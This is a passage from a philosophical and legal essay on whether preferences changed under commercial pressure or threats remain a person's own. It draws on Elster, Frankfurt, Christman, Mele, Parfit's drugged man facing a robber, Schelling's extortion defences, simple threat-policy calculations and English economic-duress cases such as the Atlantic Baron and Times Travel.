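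The customer's case is a little different from the fox's, because she could always get Assam at a price she was glad to pay. She has adapted to the merchant's price list and to her own mistake about what it meant. Still, she would resemble the fox if she began to find Assam coarse and bitter. Elster observes that people who adapt their preferences tend to disparage the option they lost and to change their preferences more than the situation requires. To stop losing money, she only needed to stop repeating the cycle of trades, and she could have done that while still thinking Assam was the better tea.

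Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knowingly shapes her wants to fit her situation. A customer who found Assam too expensive and set out to develop a taste for Bancha would be planning her character. Elster thinks this can support a person's autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but finds that Elster never clearly explains how the two processes differ. The difference can't simply be that the fox's wants change unconsciously, because people also get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks their autonomy suffers.

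Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences come from covert influence. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain a person's preference once she knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream and believe that they want it for its taste. If the management told them what it had done, they might find other reasons for eating ice cream or disown the desire, but they could no longer want it just because of the flashes. Likewise, the fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that he did so only because they were out of reach.

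The tea customer believes that she gave up Assam because liking it was her most expensive mistake. By this standard, if she would go back to it on learning about the warehouse and why the merchant set the price he did, his influence was covert and her new preference is not independent. But if he had hung a notice in the shop saying that he had too much Bancha and had set his prices accordingly, and she had read it and changed anyway, his influence would not have been covert by Colburn's test, though he would still have got exactly what he wanted. Even then, her new preference might not be independent, because Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

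### Endorsing the new ranking

On Harry Frankfurt's account, the origin of a desire is irrelevant to whether it is someone's own. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), which calls this the most influential account, a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire that it should lead her to act and has no still higher aversion to that higher-order desire. So the customer owns her preference for Bancha if she wants it to guide what she buys and has no aversion to wanting this. In a passage on moral responsibility that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt writes of someone wholeheartedly behind his desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds only that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology.

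But whatever produced the desire may also have produced the endorsement. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her that a wife should obey. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. On Frankfurt's account, the wish for obedience seems to take priority because it is the higher-order one. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on her dislike of washing the dishes and tries to revise the higher-order wish.

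The tea customer's case is milder. Her losses have given her a higher-order wish to have preferences that nobody can exploit. She approves of her new ranking because it has no cycle. But she would have approved of the other two rankings for the same reason, so her approval doesn't show that this one suits her better.

Asking her which tea is better won't help much either. She will say Bancha, because we are asking after her preference changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every hundred people who corrected a real mistake would later endorse the result, and that 90 of every hundred whom a merchant had steered would too. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that she had been steered, hearing her endorse her new ranking would lower that probability only to about 49%. A refusal to endorse it would tell us more, raising the probability to about 67%.

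It would be more informative to let her choose among the three possible rankings before she had revised anything, with no prices attached. The Cornell students reconsidered their answers under roughly these conditions. If the customer put Assam first when it cost her nothing, but Bancha first after a month of the merchant's receipts, we would have reason to think the receipts caused the change.

### Asking how the preference came about

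In John Christman's account, whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman first wrote only about desires, but his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extended the account to values, character traits and other mental states.

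The tea customer probably fails this test. She watched her preference change and didn't resist, but she misunderstood what was happening. If she had known why the Assam was so expensive, she would presumably have objected, because she wanted to correct a mistake, not help the merchant clear his stock. A customer who knew the reason and didn't mind would pass.

Christman later revised the account in a way that is more lenient towards the merchant. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the conditions from Christman's 2009 book. The person must be able to act on the trait and reflect on it critically. It must also be true that if she reflected without distortion on the trait and how it arose, she would not feel alienated from it, meaning she would not judge that it has no place in any life story she could accept as hers. The account is meant for the values that organise someone's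 life, so it hardly applies to a liking for Bancha, but it does apply to a career. A department head short of assistant professors could price the professor's swaps so that he came to rank an assistant professorship first. Ten years later the professor might learn how this happened, regret it a little, and still see the career as his.

Quante objects that the condition is ambiguous. It may rule out only deep alienation, the kind that prevents someone from presenting a settled picture of herself to others, but then almost everyone meets it, including people with serious misgivings about how they were steered. If it also rules out milder alienation, ordinary people are not wholehearted enough to meet it. He would rather presume that people are autonomous and look closely only when something challenges that presumption. A price list designed to change what the professor wants would be a good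 reason to look closely.

Mele also thinks that history matters, but his own condition covers only extreme cases. His typical example is an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become nice, and to whom manipulators give the values of a ruthless killer overnight. In *Moral Responsibility* he argues that someone is not responsible for an action if all of the following hold:

- For years her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
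- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she was not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them.
- As a result, either she cannot bring herself to act otherwise, or only the implanted values give her any ability to do so.

The tea customer meets almost none of Mele's condition. Her old preferences never ruled out wanting Bancha, which she already liked better than Ceylon. The change was small, and she made it herself after agreeing to every trade. So the condition doesn't excuse her from responsibility for what she buys. But it describes only one way of losing responsibility, and it doesn't settle whether a preference is autonomous in other respects. It also wouldn't apply if a merchant shifted someone's values a little every year, however far they had moved in the end.

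According to *Beyond History*, an article on autonomy after a preference has formed, Mele thinks that full autonomy also depends on how someone goes on holding an attitude and how it influences what she does. The customer can therefore make the preference more her own after adopting it. For example, she can try Assam again at a shop that charges the same for every tea. If she still prefers Bancha, and could have changed her mind, it matters less that the merchant once pushed her towards it.

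### The reply that every preference has outside causes

The merchant can also argue that a preference with an outside cause can still be a person's own, since otherwise nobody would have any of her own. Her liking for Assam, for example, may come from a grandmother who always served it. Spohn (2009), in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, points out that preferences change for ordinary reasons, as when someone learns of a better way to get what she wants, or simply has lunch. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, adds that changes in what people value can come from outside, from within or from nothing in particular.

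This is partly right, and it weakens the customer's complaint. Her original preference for Assam has no special authority just because it came first or was the strongest. She may have picked it up from an earlier merchant who had too much Assam to sell. Or she may have been trying for years to drink less Assam because it keeps her awake. In that case she already wanted to lose the preference she gave up, and a rule of always sacrificing the weakest preference would have preserved the wrong one.

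The defence fails, however, if it means that all outside causes are alike. Colburn accepts that independence doesn't require freedom from influence, and asks which influences prevent people from deciding for themselves. Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, argues that a small child's starting values are "just dumb luck", so it can't matter how the child got them. Mele is not convinced even about children, because a child who has learned from the results of his actions has had some part in shaping his values. The argument is even weaker for an adult with settled tastes whom someone else has led to give up the strongest of them.

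The grandmother and the merchant also influenced her differently. The grandmother served Assam, which let her find out whether she liked it, and she probably would not have kept drinking it if she had found it disgusting. The merchant's prices affected her ranking regardless of how either tea tasted. If his warehouse had been full of Ceylon, she would have ended up ranking Ceylon first, even though she used the same rule and drank the same teas.

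## Parfit's robber: giving way, refusing, and making oneself less rational

The tea merchant changed his customer's preferences without threatening her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who is threatened and responds by deliberately making himself less rational. A robber breaks into the man's house and hears him calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. He says he will start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

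Giving way and refusing are both dangerous. If the man hands over the gold, he and his children could still describe the robber's car to the police, so the robber may kill them all. If he refuses, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he is serious. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some and soon reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can't make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to fear that someone in this state will note his number plate, so he may as well leave.

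Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality. He calls this "rational irrationality", because it is rational for the man to make himself act irrationally. The pizza customer, by contrast, had reason to become more consistent under pressure. Nothing was wrong with what the man wanted before the robber arrived, and taking the drug was his best response, but the wishes he expresses while drugged are hardly his own. He did not submit, although he took the drug only because of the threat. Since the robber did not get what he demanded, the robber only attempted coercion on Nozick's conditions.

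The drug works by breaking the link between what the man cares about and what he does, so the case is less closely connected with coherence than it may seem. The drug doesn't give him cyclic preferences, and a cycle would not have helped him. A threat can work on anyone who would rather meet the demand than suffer the harm, and a man with cyclic preferences about pizza still wants his children to live. Someone who had always wanted to suffer could also be immune to torture while having coherent preferences.

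### Schelling's ways of evading extortion

In the story, the man remembers having read the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) lists several ways to evade extortion, including drugging one's brain, moving somewhere conspicuously isolated, having a court impound one's assets, and breaking the hand one signs cheques with. He concludes that being rational isn't always an advantage in the face of a threat, particularly if one can't hide one's rationality. These defences depend on the extorter knowing about them, because otherwise he will make the threat anyway.

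Most defences against a threat leave the victim's reason intact. If the man's safe had had a time lock and a notice saying so, he could truthfully have told the robber that he couldn't open it. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people who paid off the pirates raiding its coast. This seems cruel to the victims, but it lowers the pirates' chances of being paid. An agent that can limit what it is able to hand over has less reason to change its preferences.

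Schelling also discusses the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how he voted is hard to intimidate, because nobody can tell whether he complied. Preferences are partly protected in the same way, since someone who demands a new ranking sees only what the agent says and does, and the agent can pretend to comply. This protection weakens if the other party can watch for longer than the agent can keep up the pretence.

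Threateners can use the same methods. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, observes that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. He can make it more plausible by binding himself irrevocably or by putting up something he will lose if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational, appear irrational, or be irrational. If Parfit's robber had taken the drug first, the man could not have counted on him to leave once threats had become pointless. Schelling imagines two bargainers who each make a binding final offer by post. If their letters cross, they may be bound to incompatible terms, in which case the sale falls through.

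### Who profits from the change

Whether it is wise to be known as someone who changes her preferences under pressure depends on who is applying it. This reputation protects her against an ordinary money pumper, who earns money only while her preferences stay inconsistent. Suppose it costs him $20 to find out a stranger's preferences, and he earns $9 from each round of trades. If she repairs her preferences after one round, he loses $11, so he won't start if he knows that she learns quickly.

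Someone who wants her to adopt a particular ranking profits from the repair itself. If a loyal Bancha drinker is worth $50 to a merchant and a threat costs him $5 to make, he gains $45 from each customer who gives way and loses $5 on each who doesn't. He therefore has the most reason to threaten customers with a reputation for giving way.

She can respond to both by deciding in advance which ranking she would adopt if she had to repair her preferences. If she has decided to put Assam first, she can immediately stop a pumper from profiting without giving the Bancha merchant anything. This also partly protects her from the merchant in the previous case, who looked like an ordinary pumper and used his price list to steer her. She doesn't need to work out his motives if his prices don't affect which ranking she picks. But a merchant who is willing to threaten her can demand that she abandon her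 plan, and she then needs a policy about threats.

### A simple calculation

In a deliberately crude model, an agent meets a long series of strangers, each of whom could threaten it, and everyone knows its policy. The agent loses 10 if it gives way, and 100 if it refuses and the stranger carries out the threat.

If the agent's policy is to give way, every stranger threatens it, and it loses 10 per encounter. If its policy is to refuse, most strangers leave it alone because they would gain nothing. But a share q of them, whether from spite or because they have committed themselves, threaten it regardless and punish it for refusing. On average it then loses 100q per encounter, so refusing is the better policy when

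100q < 10, or q < 10/100 = 10%.

If 4 strangers in 100 are of this kind, an agent that always refuses loses 400 over a hundred encounters, while one that always gives way loses 1,000. If 15 are, the agent that refuses loses 1,500, so giving way is better. The threshold falls as the threatened harm grows relative to the demand. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, refusing would be better only if q were below 0.1%. Someone weighing his gold against his children's lives is in roughly that position.

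Changing the assumptions moves the threshold or makes having a policy pointless. In the table, p is the probability that someone who has made a threat will carry it out if the agent refuses.

| Change to the model | Average loss from giving way | Average loss from refusing | Refusing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100q | q is below 10% |
| Only half the strangers bother to threaten an agent that gives way | 5 | 100q | q is below 5% |
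| Half of those who threaten an agent that refuses are bluffing | 10 | 50q | q is below 20% |
| The agent faces one threat and will never meet anyone else | 10 | 100p | p is below 10% |
| Nobody can observe the policy, and a share r of strangers threaten everyone | 10r | 100rp | p is below 10% |

In the last two cases refusing deters nobody, so all that matters is how likely the threatener is to carry out his threat. An agent that refuses in secret suffers the punishments without deterring anyone. An agent would lose least if it had a reputation for refusing but privately gave way. It would then lose only 10q per encounter, or 0.4 when q is 4%, but it would have to keep its real policy hidden.

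There is a respectable case for paying in a single encounter. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining, the two have equivalent payoffs. The victim pays to avoid the threatened harm, and both parties end up better off than if the threat had been carried out. This is correct, but it compares paying with a harm that the threatener himself proposed. The essay adds that in practice third parties can matter, because they may draw conclusions from what the victim does. In the model, those conclusions account for the whole difference between losing 400 and losing 1,000.

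### Measuring the cost with inconsistent preferences

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how much she would lose by giving way, but an agent with cyclic preferences may have no single figure for that loss. The tea customer would pay up to $9 to swap Bancha for Assam, $5 to swap Ceylon for Bancha, and $1 to swap Assam for Ceylon. Suppose she has a tin of Assam, and someone who can do her $100 of damage orders her to exchange it for Bancha.

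If she compares the two teas directly, giving way costs her $9, and by the formula she should have a policy of refusing as long as q is below 9%. But she can also compare them by way of Ceylon. Going from Assam to Ceylon is worth $1 to her, and going from Ceylon to Bancha another $5, so by this measure she would gain $6 by obeying and have no reason to refuse. A threatener who understood her preferences would not need to threaten her, because she would pay him up to $6 to lead her to Bancha through Ceylon.

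If he demands that she change her ranking and not just her tea, the ambiguity gets worse, because she can also assess the harm by her new preferences. Once she prefers Bancha to Assam, she will find that giving way did her no harm. An agent that judged demands by the preferences it would have after complying would have no reason to resist most of them. It seems better to judge by the preferences she had before the threat, but those imply two different answers about the harm.

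Schelling suggests that we can sometimes see a person who hasn't reconciled his conflicting goals as two rational parties with different values, who decide jointly by a partly haphazard vote. A demand that is bad for one party may then suit the other, and a clever threatener will frame it to appeal to the one that minds less. The customer could guard against this by adopting a fixed rule, such as counting only direct comparisons when someone makes a demand. She would then know what she stands to lose, but her preferences would still be cyclic, and a money pumper could still exploit them.

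### Keeping to a policy when it fails

In the simple model, an agent known to refuse threats is threatened only by people who will carry them out, because everyone else stays away. Once threatened, the agent would lose 10 by giving way and 100 by refusing. It had good reason to adopt its policy of refusing, but following that policy now seems to make things worse.

One encounter often affects later ones, because others are watching. With q at 4%, an agent known to refuse loses 4 per encounter on average, and one known to give way loses 10. If giving way once would ruin the agent's reputation for good, refusing means losing 90 more today but 6 less in every later encounter, so refusing is better if more than 15 encounters are still to come. The difficult cases are the last encounter and any that nobody else will hear about.

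Philosophers have discussed such cases mainly in connection with nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that is confident it can deter an attack if it intends to retaliate, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. In 1984 David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is also rational to act on it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, makes a similar claim about permissibility, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. David Lewis disagreed with Gauthier. He accepted that intending to retaliate could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be.

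Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, applies the dispute to people who refuse threats. Two people live on a desert island and can't hide their intentions from each other. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, because it had been rational to acquire the habit of refusing.

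He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the habit made his life go better. Parfit replies by changing the story so that the habit saved the man's life some time ago, and has therefore benefited him overall, but a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the man gives up the coconut, he will soon be free. It is very hard to see why a past benefit should now make it rational for him to die.

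Gauthier argued that the drugged man's behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit answered that the robber might have watched the man take the drug and known what it does, in which case the man's crazy behaviour would achieve nothing. He might burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and he would only lose them. Being in the drugged state protects him, and the acts it causes are unwelcome side effects.

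This seems right, and it also limits what we can learn from the case about preferences, because the drug wears off. Parfit remarks in a note that if the man had to choose a disposition for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold. Changes in preferences often last longer than the threats that prompted them, so a change worth making for a quarter of an hour may not be worth making permanently.

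In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence. His new example is a farmer who shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour. The neighbour plans to stop contributing because he expects the farmer to maintain the lane alone, and the farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin if he does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he backed down, and worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier concludes that carrying out the threat would be irrational, and that a farmer who foresees this can't sincerely make it.

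A threat can still be rational as part of a general policy. Gauthier describes a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation, but it is rational if the firm still does better with the policy than without it. He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which, if carried out, would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain.

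He mentions only briefly that it may be rational to resist people who make threats, but his test applies here too. In the simple model with q at 4%, an agent that always refuses is punished four times in a hundred encounters. Each punishment leaves it 90 worse off than giving way would have, but over the hundred encounters the policy leaves it 600 better off. By this test it is rational to refuse each time. If one of the threats would mean a loss of 5,000, however, the loss from refusing it would exceed everything the policy had saved, and the agent should give way.

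That exception is dangerous once people know about it, because it gives threateners a reason to threaten something enormous. Gauthier had earlier recognised a related problem, and Parfit quotes him as saying that a person may reasonably believe any qualification to his habit of ignoring threats would make the habit less valuable in advance. An agent therefore has to choose between a policy with a known weakness and one that might require it to destroy itself.

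The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, since Parfit agrees that people should acquire the dispositions that will serve them best. He denies only that every act following from such a disposition is rational. There are still ordinary objections to acquiring one. Lewis notes in *Devil's Bargains* that forming a deterrent intention may be too risky or unlikely to succeed, or may damage relations between the parties, and that there may be better means of dissuasion. Parfit's man faces a similar risk, since he might hurt his children while drugged, though he has no gun and thinks this unlikely.

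Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality. Parfit replies that this wouldn't make the theory true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone named Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but false. Similarly, believing that rationality requires coherence may save people from paying a pumper's fees, but that is no evidence that the belief is true.

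### Inconsistency as protection

Parfit's man became irrational for a few minutes to protect himself from a robber. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a blog post from 2026, suggests that inconsistent preferences may also protect people from themselves in everyday life. Its example is Alice, who wants to be successful but has only her own impression to measure her success by. She doesn't apply to a prestigious university, because a rejection would lower that impression, and picks a worse one that is sure to take her. This improves her impression of her success but makes her less successful.

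In a second version of the story, Alice also cares whether her friend sees her as successful. She feels slightly guilty about playing it safe, since the friend might think less of her for it, and applies to the better university after all. Her two aims together bring her closer to success than the first did alone, though neither aim is success itself. The post models her as acting sometimes on one set of preferences and sometimes on the other.

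One commenter objects that people avoid fooling themselves in this way because they care about "doing the real thing". That would be another preference, which need not conflict with the others. Another commenter asks whether the two aims wouldn't have to fit into a single utility function. In Alice's case they easily could. If she gives fixed weights to her self-image and her friend's opinion, her preferences can be coherent, and her guilt would have the same effect. Her preferences become inconsistent only if the weights change between decisions, and the example doesn't show that this helps her. The post presents the idea as a hypothesis to formalise and explore.

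The suggestion is more promising against threats, where being hard to predict has some value. Suppose that a threatener gains 10 if the agent gives way and loses 5 if he has to punish it. If the agent gives way with probability y, a threat pays only when

10y > 5(1 − y), or y > 1/3.

An agent that gives way slightly less than a third of the time will therefore deter everyone who threatens for profit. It loses about 70q per encounter to the share q who threaten regardless, because it sometimes gives way, whereas an agent that always refuses loses 100q. So an agent with two sets of preferences, one that leads it to give way and one that leads it to refuse, could do better than a resolute agent.

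But a coherent agent could get the same benefit by rolling a die. It could also choose the odds, while an inconsistent agent has to hope that its moods produce the right odds and that the threatener can't influence them. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, values that make disciplinary threats less effective. A settled indifference to punishment doesn't require conflicting preferences.

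An agent might also keep an inconsistency because removing it would make them worse off. Parfit imagines a writer, Kate, who cares most about making her books as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she regards this as irrational because it makes her worse off. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be worse off still. She can say that her overwork is irrational but she is not, since it would be irrational to give up the desire that causes it. A pizza customer could defend his cycle in the same way if reversing any of his three preferences would spoil his enjoyment of pizza, but not if he could drop one and hardly notice.

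## A shipbuilder's price demand: what standing a change made under duress has afterwards

Parfit's man needed a defence for fifteen minutes, but a company that gives way to a commercial threat may have to live with the new terms for years. Judges have therefore had to decide whether it can get out of them later. In English law, duress is illegitimate pressure that lets the pressured party cancel an agreement, which stands until they do. They can lose this right by affirmation, which means continuing to accept the agreement after the pressure has ended.

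### The Atlantic Baron

On 10 April 1972 Hyundai agreed to build an oil tanker, the Atlantic Baron, for North Ocean Shipping at a fixed price in US dollars, payable in five instalments. Hyundai provided a letter of credit, in effect a bank's promise to return North Ocean's instalments if Hyundai defaulted. After North Ocean had paid the first instalment, the dollar lost 10% of its value, and Hyundai demanded 10% more on each of the other four. The increase would have restored each of those payments to about 99% of its original value (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99), but Hyundai had no right to change the price.

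According to Case Judgments' *North Ocean Shipping Co Ltd v Hyundai Construction Co Ltd*, a summary for students, North Ocean sent the next two instalments at the old price and Hyundai refused them. Hyundai would not go on building without the increase and turned down arbitration. The report of the case in Lloyd's Law Reports (1979) describes a threat to terminate the contract. North Ocean was about to conclude a lucrative deal to hire the tanker out to Shell and feared losing the deal if the ship wasn't ready. It gave in on 28 June 1973, explaining by telex that it wanted to stay on friendly terms and was not giving up its rights. Hyundai then increased the letter of credit to match.

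Hyundai delivered the tanker on 27 November 1974, and North Ocean paid what it still owed, including the increase, without objecting. North Ocean first took legal steps to recover the extra money on 30 July 1975, eight months later.

Mr Justice Mocatta decided the case in July 1978. He first had to settle whether North Ocean's promise to pay more was a contract, since English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and Hyundai already had a duty to build the ship. He held that the larger letter of credit counted as something in return, though friendly relations did not.

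Mocatta then held in *North Ocean Shipping Co Ltd v Hyundai Construction Co Ltd* that a threat to break a contract can amount to economic duress, and that Hyundai's threat did. He quoted an earlier judge, Isaacs, who counted pressure on someone's property or rights as compulsion, not only pressure on the person. Mocatta considered it irrelevant that Hyundai hadn't known about the Shell deal, and thought the yard might have demanded even more if it had.

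North Ocean could therefore have cancelled the increase and recovered its money, but it lost because Mocatta concluded that it had affirmed the new price by making the final payments without protest and then delaying so long. It waited eight months after Hyundai had handed over the ship and could no longer threaten to withhold it, so the decision is less hard than it may seem on a company that had reserved its rights in the telex.

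### What counts as duress

English judges require three things for economic duress: the pressure must be illegitimate, it must have caused the victim to agree, and the victim must have had no reasonable alternative. The first and third resemble Wertheimer's two-part test for coercion. A threat to break a contract is usually illegitimate. The pressure fairly clearly caused North Ocean to agree, because it had twice tried to pay the old price. Its alternatives were poor, since Hyundai had refused arbitration and a court award years later would not have saved the Shell deal.

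*Economic duress*, a guide by the law firm CMS, quotes Lord Scarman in a case about a trade union that was holding up a ship. He said that in the classic case of duress, the victim submits intentionally because she realises that she has no other practical choice. He was correcting judges who had sometimes described duress as overpowering the victim's will. On his view, a victim of duress can reason perfectly well. If North Ocean had carelessly agreed to pay more when it could easily have bought the same tanker elsewhere, its claim of duress would have been weaker.

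Most money pumps don't come close to meeting these conditions, because the victim can refuse to trade. The extorter who tells the pizza customer to change his ranking or face ruin may meet all three, at least if the ruin would be unlawful.

### When the threatened act is lawful

Unlike Hyundai, the airline in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case, threatened to do something lawful. Times Travel was a small family business that sold almost nothing except plane tickets to and from Pakistan. Only this airline flew those routes, and it could end Times Travel's contract at one month's notice, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021). Times Travel and other agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. Lewis Silkin's *The Supreme Court rules on lawful economic duress* reports that in September 2012 the airline gave notice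 and offered a new contract, under which Times Travel would give up its claims for past commission.

Times Travel accepted and later argued that it had done so under duress. It won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal. All five Supreme Court judges also ruled against it.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but he found only two situations in which English courts had given a remedy for it. In the first, someone uses his knowledge of a crime to get a benefit. In an 1866 case, a bank discovered that a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. Its representatives implied that they might have the son prosecuted, which could mean transportation for life, and the father took on the debt. The House of Lords held the agreement invalid.

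In the second situation, someone who already faces a legal claim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up. James Ting, the former chairman of a collapsed company, failed to give its liquidators the information he owed them. He also used forgery and false evidence to oppose a scheme they needed to raise money. With a court deadline approaching, they agreed to drop all claims against him, and he stopped opposing the scheme. The Privy Council held the agreement invalid.

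In the other example, a ship's owners had promised it to a company sending scrap metal to China, but hired it out to somebody else. They assured the company that they would find a substitute and pay full compensation, so it didn't look for another ship. When time had run short, they offered a substitute only if the company gave up its claims. The company accepted under protest. Arbitrators found that it had acted under duress, and a judge upheld their decision in 2012.

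In both cases the threatener had helped to create the victim's lack of alternatives, like the man in Zimmerman's example who removed the lifejacket before offering a rescue. Lord Hodge thought this important. He did not think one party's much greater strength was enough for duress, since English law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power. English law also has no general duty of good faith in making contracts, so he held that Times Travel would have lost even if the airline had made its demand in bad faith, as the fifth judge, Lord Burrows, used the term.

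The judges also wanted commercial law to be clear and certain, which has little to do with whether Times Travel chose freely. Suppose a landlord refuses to renew a lease unless his tenant changes her ranking of pizzas. He isn't exploiting a crime or escaping a legal claim, so his threat would probably fit neither situation. Yet the tenant has no more reason to regard the new ranking as her own than if he had threatened to break her windows. An agreement can be enforceable even though one party had little real choice, so a preference could also pass the legal test without being the agent's own.

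### Hobbes on promises made from fear

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that acting from fear is compatible with acting freely. A man who throws his goods overboard because he fears the ship will sink does so willingly, since he could have kept them. Hobbes therefore thinks that promises made from fear are binding in the state of nature, where there is no government. A captive who promises an enemy a ransom for his life owes the money because he has received something in return.

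Hobbes held that even a promise to pay a robber is binding until the civil law releases the person who made it. This qualification brings him closer to the English judges, because a court that cancels an agreement for duress provides that release. Hobbes and the judges also agree that the victim acts intentionally. But Hobbes treats the promise as binding unless the law intervenes, whereas Mocatta would have let North Ocean cancel its agreement because of how Hyundai had obtained it.

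Hobbes's position has some practical appeal. If captives never had to pay the ransoms they promised, captors would have less reason to release them in exchange for a promise. A captive may therefore want to be able to make a binding promise, even though he would prefer not to be a captive at all.

### When a right to cancel hurts the victim

In *Credible Coercion* (2004), the legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make a similar argument about modern law. If a threat is credible, meaning that the threatener would carry it out if the victim refused, a right to cancel may only lead him to do so. They conclude that such a right helps the victim only if the threat isn't credible or if the law can deter people from making threats.

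In an invented example, a buyer still owes a shipyard $80 million for a tanker that will be worth $95 million to her. The yard demands $8 million more and threatens to abandon the contract otherwise and pay her $3 million in damages. Whether the threat is credible depends on the yard's cost of finishing the ship. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| What happens | If finishing costs $86 million | If finishing costs $82 million |
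|---|---|---|
| The yard finishes at the old price | Yard loses 6, buyer gains 15 | Yard loses 2, buyer gains 15 |
| The yard walks away | Yard loses 3, buyer gains 3 | Yard loses 3, buyer gains 3 |
| The buyer pays the extra 8 for good | Yard gains 2, buyer gains 7 | Yard gains 6, buyer gains 7 |

If finishing costs $86 million, the yard's threat to walk away is credible, because it loses less by doing so than by finishing at the old price. If the buyer could agree to pay the extra $8 million and recover it afterwards, the yard would foresee this and walk away, so her right to cancel would reduce her gain from $7 million to $3 million. If finishing costs only $82 million, the yard is bluffing. With a right to cancel, she can agree, take delivery and recover the extra money, which raises her gain from $7 million to $15 million.

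If courts always allowed cancellation, a buyer who couldn't tell bluffs from credible threats would gain $8 million when the yard was bluffing and lose $4 million when it wasn't. The rule would help her on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of threats were credible. She would do better still if courts enforced the new price only after credible threats. In a companion article, *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recommend that courts do this by investigating credibility, at least when someone threatens not to deal with the other party.

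Such an investigation would often be difficult. Hyundai's refusal of two payments suggests that it was serious, but a determined bluffer might have done the same. A threatener can also make his own threat more credible. Suppose the yard would have finished the ship at the old price of $82 million, losing $2 million, because walking away would lose it $3 million. But it has announced its threat to all its customers, and backing down would lose it another $4 million in reputation. Finishing at the old price would now lose it $6 million, so it would rather walk away. The threat is credible only because the yard announced it, so courts that enforce the new price because the threat was credible reward the yard for committing itself.

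*Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (2016) builds a different test on this point, treating a threat as unlawfully coercive only if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. By this standard, the yard with costs of $86 million was giving a warning, since it would have walked away anyway. The yard that staked its reputation was making a threat, however credible that threat had become. The economist Steven Shavell has suggested that a threat is wrongful if it exploits a monopoly the threatener created through his own harmful conduct. This test fits Ting and the owners of the scrap-metal ship well, but it fits Hyundai less well because North Ocean depended on Hyundai through an ordinary contract.

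The example also takes the damages as fixed. If the yard expected to pay $7 million for walking away, it would finish the ship at either cost, and the buyer would get the full $15 million. So part of the problem is that the yard would pay too little for breaking the contract, though a court can't always collect damages from a foreign shipyard. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's argument is strongest when nobody can deter the threat or make it more expensive to carry out.

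### Treating a repair as provisional

North Ocean probably acted sensibly when it gave way, but Mocatta still found that it had acted under duress. The agreement took effect, and for a time North Ocean could cancel it. Lord Diplock, whom the UK Supreme Court discusses in Times Travel, explained that the law treats consent obtained by such pressure as revocable. Someone who repairs her inconsistent preferences under pressure could likewise regard the new ones as provisional.

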